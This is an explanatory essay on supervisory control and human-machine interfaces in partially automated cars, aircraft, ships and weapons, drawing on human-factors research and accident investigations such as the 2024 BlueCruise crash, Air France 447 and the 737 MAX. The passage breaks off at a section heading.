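# Human-machine interfaces and human control of semi-autonomous vehicles and weapons

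## What semi-autonomous systems ask of the person in charge

A semi-autonomous system performs a task by itself for stretches of time while a person remains responsible for supervising it or taking over. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, airliners on autopilot, and naval guns that find and shoot at incoming missiles while a crew watches. The person and the machine exchange information and instructions through a human-machine interface, which consists of displays, warnings, controls and sensors. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have studied the supervisor's role since the 1960s.

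### A drive on Interstate 10

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man in San Antonio, Texas, was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E to a charging station, following the route on his navigation screen. He had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system for hands-free driving on certain highways. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

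The car kept to the middle of its lane, held the speed the driver had set and slowed behind slower traffic, using data from a windscreen camera, five radars and a detailed map. The driver had to watch for hazards and failures of the automation, and brake or steer at once if either occurred.

The interface carried information both ways between the car and the driver. An icon on the instrument panel showed whether the car was in hands-free or hands-required mode, and a chime and a visual warning would come on if the sensors detected a hazard ahead. A camera on the steering column estimated where the driver was looking, and a sensor in the steering wheel detected his hands. If he looked away for 5 continuous seconds, he would get a first alert. If he still did not look up, the alerts would grow more urgent, and the car would eventually brake to about 6 mph or to a stop.

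Ford's servers hold ten minutes of data from earlier in the trip, during which the car switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it dropped from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert. The driver responded quickly both times and had his hands on the wheel within 2 seconds.

About five and a half minutes after those data end, the Ford hit a stationary Honda in the same lane at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked. In the last 5 seconds, the Ford's driver had looked mostly at the centre screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarts the 5-second timer, so the monitoring software classified him as attentive and issued no alert. He may well not have known that above 65 mph Ford's cruise control does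 not slow for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to avoid sudden braking for signs and overpasses, but the NTSB found no mention of it in the owner's manual.

### Supervisory control

The general name for the driver's job is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict and a broad definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. It does so by measuring, acting, measuring the result and correcting, with no person in the loop. BlueCruise does this when the camera detects a drift to the left, a motor turns the wheel and the camera detects the effect. In the broad sense, the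 computer need only condense data for a display or expand a short command into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback.

The term "supervisory control" rests on an analogy with a manager who gives staff general instructions and gets back summaries. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate remotely.

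Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. On Interstate 10 the driver planned when he chose a route and decided to use BlueCruise, and he instructed when he set the speed. Monitoring then took up nearly all of the rest of the drive. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. This is easy because the operator can see everything that matters, has one button to press and does little harm by pressing it late.

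Their report describes supervision as more intermittent than continuous, and as relying more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. That description fits a power station well but a car rather badly. Monitoring a car is mostly mental, but intervening depends entirely on hand-eye coordination and has to happen within a second or two. At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 110 feet every second.

### Four functions a machine can take over

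Calling a task "automated" does not specify which part of it the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and the model is meant to help them choose. It is based on the premise that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it.

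A lane-keeping car automates sensing, analysis, decision and action, but only for a narrow part of driving. Its camera and radars gather data on lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Software works out the car's position and its distance from the vehicle ahead, then picks a steering angle and a speed, which the motors and brakes carry out. At the same time, the driver has to perform the same four functions for everything else, such as debris, a swerving car in the next lane or a parked car, and check what the automation is doing.

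An air defence system such as Patriot, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, divides the work between operator and machine differently. Radar detects and tracks objects. Software classifies each track, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, and ranks the threats. After an order to engage, the launcher and guidance system carry it out. People argue mainly about the decision to fire, which either an operator or the software can make, but classification matters to that argument too. An operator who sees a symbol labelled "missile" is relying on the label, and unless the console offers some independent evidence, the decision can hardly be better than the classification.

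Other military software performs only the first two functions. The Pentagon's Maven system picks out objects of interest in drone footage, and people decide what to do about them, according to an April 2026 paper on AI in weapons from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

### The SAE levels and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

The usual vocabulary for cars is the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, published in 2014. The US road safety regulator uses these levels in all its publications and rules.

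| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Does not arise |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver, immediately |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, when the car signals |
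| 4, high automation | Car, within set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5, full automation | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

The third column changes only once, between Level 2 and Level 3, a boundary that SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014) identified as a key distinction. Up to Level 2, a driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide. From Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task and the person may stop watching. The person's one remaining duty at Level 3 is to respond to a takeover request, the machine's signal that somebody must resume control. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) adds that the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has some time to get ready.

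*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". By this test, the San Antonio driver was neglecting his job when he kept looking at his screen, because his car was running a Level 2 system. Had it been running a Level 3 system within its limits, he could properly have looked at the screen, and the failure to detect the Honda would have been the system's.

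The levels only assign duties and are not a safety ranking. The standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines each level by the role the design expects of a person or machine, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A level also does not show what other protection a car has. According to SAE International's summary of the 2021 edition, a car with driving automation at any level may also have crash avoidance features. BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, will run with automatic emergency braking switched off, while a car with no driving automation may have it switched on. A level applies to the function in use at the moment, not to the vehicle, so the Mach-E in San Antonio passed between Levels 0, 1 and 2 within ten minutes.

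Each of these functions, short of Level 5, is designed for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Hands-free BlueCruise needs a Ford-approved highway with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, visible markings on both sides of the lane, lanes and curves within certain dimensions, and a speed of no more than 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to hands-required mode.

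The San Antonio crash happened inside these limits, on an approved road, in clear weather, under street lighting. The domain defines where a system will run, but a car can still meet things there that it cannot handle. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to deal with them. At Level 3 the designers have to make the system handle them or ensure that it requests a takeover in time, because they have told the driver that looking away is allowed.

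### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on weapons use a different pair of terms. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. A Patriot battery that holds fire until an operator orders each engagement has a human in the loop. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against missiles in the last seconds of their flight, normally has one on the loop: the crew switches it on, it finds and fires at targets by itself, and the crew can halt it. (By this definition the driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop as well.)

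The hardware does not determine which arrangement applies. ARI counts Patriot, Phalanx and the US Navy's Aegis system among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army has run Patriot with how the Navy has run Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and procedures.

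Parasuraman and colleagues include a ten-step scale of automated decision-making. At the fifth step, the computer carries out its proposal if the person approves; at the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the proposal within a limited time. The operator may be looking at the same screen and the same proposal in both cases. If the time limit is too short for a person to read the proposal, check it against other information and decide, the veto is a formality, and so is an approval that the operator has to give at that pace.

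An operator's time to decide can be limited even without a timer in the software. For example, a hypothetical missile flying at 300 metres a second and first detected at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to classify it and the interceptor must leave 20 seconds before impact, the operator has 20 seconds. If the operator must judge three such missiles one after another in that time, each decision gets less than 7 seconds. A long queue of proposed targets also shortens the time for each decision, even when there is no incoming attack, and ARI considers it unclear whether analysts working with Maven in the 2026 war with Iran could truly assess its recommendations.

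The group wants the US Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems, presumably those such as Phalanx. The minimum would stop the worst cases of rubber-stamping. Five seconds is enough to read a label and press a key, but whether it is enough to question the label depends on what else the operator can see. The dispute over "meaningful human control" is about how much more a person needs to be in control.

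### The problem

Drivers and missile operators are in a similar position. They are still responsible for the task but no longer actively do it, so they lose the information it gave them and the practice that kept them good at it. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors for this reason, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

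The driver was still responsible for the car in the San Antonio crash. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The car was steering and holding its speed, which left the driver to supervise. The driver probably had less information about the road as a result, because a person has to watch the road to steer but can look away for a second while supervising and find that nothing has changed. One crash is not enough to establish whether the driver was also out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that losing practice is the most serious loss for a supervisor, who has to take over when something unusual has happened.

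## Why a person who only watches is badly placed to take over

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process plant, such as a chemical works or power station, can make the operator's job harder. In these plants, a computer holds temperatures and pressures steady while an operator monitors it from a control room. By November 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the five-page paper, according to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), a tribute by Strauch, a retired member of the NTSB's staff.

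### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, even if they regard him as unreliable and want him out of the system. Nobody chose the remaining tasks because they suit a person. The operator has to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call somebody more experienced.

Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot follow each of the computer's decisions as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors. They can only judge whether the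 results look acceptable, but the plant's owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Taking over requires practised skill. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments and a smooth change in output, whereas a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Experienced operators know how much to adjust and when, but this ability fades without use (the section on loss of skill covers how fast). An operator who is out of practice has to wait and see what each adjustment does. If the plant responds oddly, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction.

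Taking over also requires knowing what the system is currently doing. Operators who were about to run a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm goes off has no time to do this. Monitoring also gives him little reason to build a detailed picture of the plant beforehand, and no practice in controlling it.

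A person who only watches usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Automation can make a plant safer overall even if it leaves the operator worse at taking over. Suppose a control system fails once in 1,000 hours and the operator rescues it 95 times out of 100. That leaves 5 failures without a rescue in 100,000 hours. Now suppose a better system fails once in 10,000 hours, but its operator is out of practice and rescues it only 70 times out of 100. That leaves 3 in the same period. The gain would disappear only if the operator succeeded half the time or less. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on how much skill operators lose, and Bainbridge's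 paper gives no estimate of this.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge's recommendation depends mainly on how much time a failure leaves to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For failures between these two speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced until they no longer have to think about them.

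An aircraft in flight cannot shut down safely, and a car in a motorway lane cannot easily do so either. A driver doing 74.7 mph has very little time to react to a stationary vehicle ahead. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the car on Interstate 10 needed working automatic braking, and a more attentive driver would have been a poor substitute.

She proposed alarms to help with monitoring, if necessary with further alarms to check them, though she warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control, so the system should also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movements. She rejected staging extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

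To maintain operators' skills, she suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The claim about half an hour goes back to Norman Mackworth, who studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force. In the clock test he published in 1948, a person watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. Sessions usually lasted two hours, with about 12 double steps every half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. If the pointer moved once a second, about one movement in 150 was a double step.

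Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of the session, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is real, but a 10 per cent drop hardly justifies Bainbridge's description of monitoring as "humanly impossible". Mackworth also found that people did better with shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback on their performance, and, for a while, with amphetamines.

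Teichner (1972), in a report for the US Office of Naval Research, pooled 37 vigilance studies that used simple signals. The percentage of signals people detected depended mainly on factors such as the kind of signal and how well they could detect it at the outset. Other experimenters found that people missed fewer signals if they had an additional job that kept them attentive, which suggests that monotony causes some of the misses.

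The clock test gave a signal every two and a half minutes, which made it easier in that respect than supervising a good autopilot, where a serious failure may not come for months. But its signal was harder to detect. People could easily miss the double step while looking straight at it, whereas a stopped car under street lighting is hard to miss. Mackworth's participants missed signals while watching a clock with nothing else to look at, while the driver in San Antonio had his eyes mostly on a screen. The experiments therefore support Bainbridge's premise for a radar operator staring at a display, but for drivers the bigger question is why they look elsewhere.

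### Losing track of the situation

Testing Bainbridge's premise about knowledge required a different kind of experiment, in which researchers take the automation away and measure how well people cope. At that moment, a person needs what researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor who no longer follows the task closely enough to step in well is "out of the loop".

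Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran the best-known early test in 1995. Students made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The system did more of the deciding in some conditions than in others, and then it failed. The more it had done, the less the students tended to know about the situation and the worse they performed without it. They knew more and performed better after intermediate levels of automation than after full automation.

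A later review expressed these results as rank correlations, where +1 means the measure always rises with automation, 0 means there is no consistent relation, and −1 means it always falls. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure, and 0 for workload. The students with more automation had lost track of the task without reporting less effort.

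Strauch recounts older work in which Wickens and Kessel also found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one. One plausible reason is that a person controlling a system by hand gets information from his own actions. If he turns a wheel and the vehicle barely responds, he knows something is wrong.

The result also holds for ships, at least in simulation. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload*, had helmsmen take a coastal trading vessel along set routes in the Baltic and questioned them several times about the situation. They knew less when the autopilot was navigating than when they steered, and less when their workload was high than when it was low. The two effects added up, so helmsmen knew least when they were busy and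 the autopilot was navigating.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* gives a weapons example from flight simulations. Pilots made more tracking errors when they worked manually than under either partial or full automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers therefore recommended leaving the release decision to the pilot on performance grounds alone, apart from any question of responsibility.

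### Eighteen experiments pooled

Experiments like these are small and do not all agree. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled the results of 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it took over later functions in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

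The experiments measured such different things that the team could not average their results directly. Instead, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting only statistically significant differences, and correlated the ranks with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
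| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, performance was better in routine operation but worse after the automation broke down. The team called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The evidence is strongest for the improvement in routine performance. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no change in four and rose in two. The link between automation and workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

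The losses seemed to grow sharply when the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation. They advised designers to leave people some part in deciding and acting if it matters how well those people cope with a breakdown.

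The −0.90 is less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, reports one of the two, which compared three aids for a supervisory task. People had trouble returning to manual work only after using the most automated aid. The result fits the idea of a threshold, but two experiments from one group cannot establish where that threshold lies in other kinds of work.

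Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with many more people in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. They trained 204 students on simulated air traffic control and split them into two equal groups. For one group, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether each pair would come too close and, if so, acted. For the other, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six.

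Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, though they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. A 12-second delay probably matters little when two aircraft are still minutes apart, but a car at motorway speed would travel a quarter of a mile in that time.

A second experiment from the University of Western Australia, published the same year with 192 participants, complicates the advice to prefer less automation. This time the software failed only once. When highlighting was the only aid and it failed, the share of people who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than when the fully automatic system failed, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look. But when people had both aids and only the automatic one failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had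 the automatic one alone. Unreliable highlighting steered people's attention away from the danger, so leaving the final decision to a person is not enough if the machine also controls where that person looks.

### Does the trade-off hold for professionals?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning study control rooms. By 2018 they had spent about twenty years on realistic simulator experiments in which, by their account, human factors models predicted little. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, published that year, they pointed out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments had used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four experiments showed hardly any sign of the trade-off.

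The complaint about the sample is fair, but it is weak evidence that professionals are unaffected. Only one of the four experiments, on air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a breakdown. It scored zero, but under the pooling method a zero can also mean the experiment was too small to find a difference.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Contrary to the lumberjack model, workload did not fall, and crews with more automation handled failures no worse than those with less.

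The other camp replied in 2020 with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), in which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections. The most serious is that the computer support never failed. The crews had a working aid while they dealt with a failed valve in the plant, so there was no reason to expect more automation to hurt their performance.

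The other objections vary in strength. The awareness measure asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment, and a well-trained operator may know that without knowing the current readings. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test one half of the supposed trade-off. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few to detect a difference. When the crews rated their own experience, they did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these came from professionals describing their own experience.

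Wickens and colleagues conceded that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings and called the question open. The student experiments show that people with a few hours' training cope worse when they lose automation they have been relying on. The nuclear experiment is useful to designers of procedure aids because crews mostly deal with plant faults, and more support did no visible harm there. Neither shows how a professional copes when a system that has worked for months suddenly fails. The two sides have kept arguing, more recently about what should count as an automation failure.

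### Norman's objection

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the trouble came from poor feedback, not from automation as such. An airliner's captain can hand control to the autopilot or to the first officer. If the aircraft then keeps pulling to one side, the first officer will mention it, but an autopilot of that period would keep correcting without alerting the captain until it could correct no further. A captain who hands over to the first officer is therefore better informed, though no more involved in the flying.

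Bainbridge saw part of this when she warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault. The lumberjack camp also accepts part of it. In slides for a 2021 NASA talk, Wickens wrote that transparency, which lets people see directly what the automation is doing and can do, can reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested the principle in three studies with licensed nuclear crews and, as its title indicates, reports benefits.

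The meta-analysis offers Norman less support. Onnasch and her colleagues checked whether the type of display affected the trade-off and found no relation, though they had too few experiments to rule one out. Nobody in the pooled studies had experienced a failure of the automation during training, so the results also don't show how far Bainbridge's remedy would reduce the losses.

Better feedback can solve only some of the problems Bainbridge described. It can keep supervisors informed, but it doesn't give them practice at manual control. They also have to look at it, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch a display if the computer behind it almost never failed. She wondered whether people might learn less about the plant from a display that makes everything clear at a glance, since they would no longer have to think about what they saw.

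A display is also limited to what the machine's sensors and software have detected. In the San Antonio crash, if the Ford had not detected the Honda, a display of every vehicle it had detected would have shown the driver an empty lane. He would have had to look at the road to discover that the display was wrong.

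## Knowing what the machine is doing and what it will do next

A driver can see where other cars are by looking at the road, but he needs the interface and some knowledge of how his own car works to tell whether it is in hands-free or hands-required mode and whether it will brake for what is ahead. Pilots and helmsmen have the same problem. In several of the worst accidents with automated aircraft and ships, the crew misunderstood what the machine was doing.

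### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it behaves and what its controls do. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another, such as typing a password with caps lock on. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats mode errors as a joint breakdown between user and machine, because they require both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

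Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that having many modes lets pilots carry out a task in whichever way suits the circumstances, but also requires them to know what each mode does, choose between modes and keep track of the active one. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in, and therefore what it is doing and what it will do next. Endsley's three levels of situation awareness apply to it directly. A pilot has to perceive the label "V/S" on a display, but he can read it correctly and still fail to understand that the autopilot is holding a fixed vertical speed whatever the terrain below, or to anticipate that it will level off at the altitude he selected.

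Pilots do not always know what their aircraft's automation is doing. In a simulator test from the early 1990s, 20 airline pilots, six of them new to computerised cockpits, had to abandon a take-off. Thirteen did not understand how the automatic throttle worked during the take-off run, three understood it but could not apply what they knew, and four responded correctly. Later in the flight, the radio signal that guides the descent failed. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display where the indications had disappeared.

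Indirect mode changes, which the person did not command, are the hardest to follow. Someone who presses a button expects a result and looks for it. But the mode may also change because the aircraft reaches a set altitude, a sensor fails or a protective limit takes effect. The pilot may then have no reason to check, and the only sign may be a few letters on a screen. In 2013 the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco pulled the thrust levers back by hand. Because of the mode he had selected shortly before, this made the automatic throttle stop controlling speed, but he believed it was still doing so. The aircraft got too slow and hit a sea wall, and three people died.

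### One dial with two meanings

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, only 162 of them on the A320, according to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew had planned an instrument approach to one end of the runway, followed by a visual manoeuvre to land from the other. When the controller warned of a delay, they decided to fly the complete radio-beacon procedure for the other end instead. They then accepted the controller's offer to shorten it by guiding them by radar to the start of the final approach. In the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the Commission concluded that the crew's attention slackened during the guidance. The guidance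 left them out of line with the approach track, so they suddenly had to correct their course, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent at the same time, and they left the descent to the autopilot.

A single knob on the A320's autopilot panel sets the descent, and a separate button selects whether the number is an angle in degrees or a vertical speed. The panel of that period showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as −3.3 and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as −33. At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet a minute, a 3.3-degree descent is a normal approach and takes the aircraft down by about 820 feet a minute (14,200 × tan 3.3°). The same two digits in vertical-speed mode produce a descent four times as steep.

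The aircraft left 5,000 feet at about the right place but descended at 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800, and it hit a mountain, killing 87 people. It struck at 2,620 feet, at a point where it should have been at 4,300 feet, according to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the RVS research group at Bielefeld University.

The Commission could not establish the cause of the steep descent with certainty. It thought it "quite probable" that the captain had confused the modes or set the wrong number, and very improbable that the panel had malfunctioned. Neither pilot noticed the steep descent. They skipped many of the prescribed call-outs and height checks, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

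The crew's navigation screen showed the aircraft's position on a map, but no side view of the descent or the high ground. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission asked for the target value on the main flight display, unambiguous units on the panel and clearer differences between the symbols of the two modes. Airbus later gave vertical speed four digits, so that a pilot expecting −3.3 would see −3300 instead.

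The two pilots would arguably have caught the error if they had made their call-outs. The Commission accepted that the crew had performed poorly, but thought lapses in cross-checking could recur at any level of training. It also noted that the authorities had put particular effort into evaluating this cockpit before certifying it. Their test flights had not exposed the problem, perhaps because test pilots are rarely as distracted as this crew was.

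### Protection that disappeared

A sensor fault can change an aircraft's flight control mode, as it did on Air France 447. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of the Airbus A330 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot and automatic thrust then disconnected, and the flight control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, which means raising the nose so far that the wings lose much of their lift, but alternate law removes this protection.

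The change appeared as a text message on a central screen, and one co-pilot read part of it aloud. The other kept pulling back on his sidestick. The aircraft, with 228 people on board, climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines whether the wing stalls. The warning also stopped when the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers treated such readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to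 steer, disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating nose-up inputs. Meanwhile, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail from about 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and neither pilot commented on it.

Neither co-pilot identified the stall. The BEA thought the one at the controls might have believed they were flying too fast. Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient and had begun replacing them two days before the accident. European regulators ordered airlines to replace them afterwards. The BEA's recommendations on the interface included studying an angle-of-attack display and reviewing the logic of the stall warning and the flight director. Better probes make this mode change rarer but don't help a crew that has to fly in alternate law.

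### A function the crew had not heard of

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines changed its handling at high angles of attack. If the angle got too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and it could act again five seconds after a pilot corrected the movement.

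On 29 October 2018 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. The control column had been shaking to warn of a stall, and the displays showed warnings that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings differed, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. An alert for differing angle-of-attack readings did not work because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

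The pilots therefore could not tell from the cockpit that one faulty sensor was causing all of this. On older 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric trim from running nose-down. Boeing had removed that safeguard for MCAS because it would have stopped MCAS from working. The situation was hard to diagnose but survivable. The evening before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

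Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after Boeing had told airlines how to respond. The crew switched off the electric trim as instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing the cause was not enough at that speed. (The NTSB complained that the Ethiopian investigators had neglected the crew's own part, including their failure to reduce thrust.)

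The NTSB had already criticised Boeing's safety assessment in 2019. Boeing had assumed pilots would promptly recognise and correct an unwanted trim movement, but its simulator tests had left out the other alerts a failed sensor would set off. In the redesigned aircraft, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the column. The alert for disagreeing sensors is now standard, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

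### Losing the steering without losing it

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors. Before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor at the neighbouring console to take over the throttles. While making this change on a touch-screen, the crew also transferred the steering. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering was working.

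Two features of the interface made this easier. The steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other accepting. The software also allowed a sailor to link the two propeller throttles or control them separately. The second sailor slowed one propeller, thinking he was slowing both, so the ship turned more sharply towards the tanker. The screens showed which station had the steering, but nobody on the bridge worked it out in time. The ships collided about three minutes after the transfer.

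The NTSB found that the touch-screen design made these errors more likely, but that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. In 2019 the Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers, which let a sailor feel when he has moved only one of the two levers.

### Airbus, Boeing and the final say

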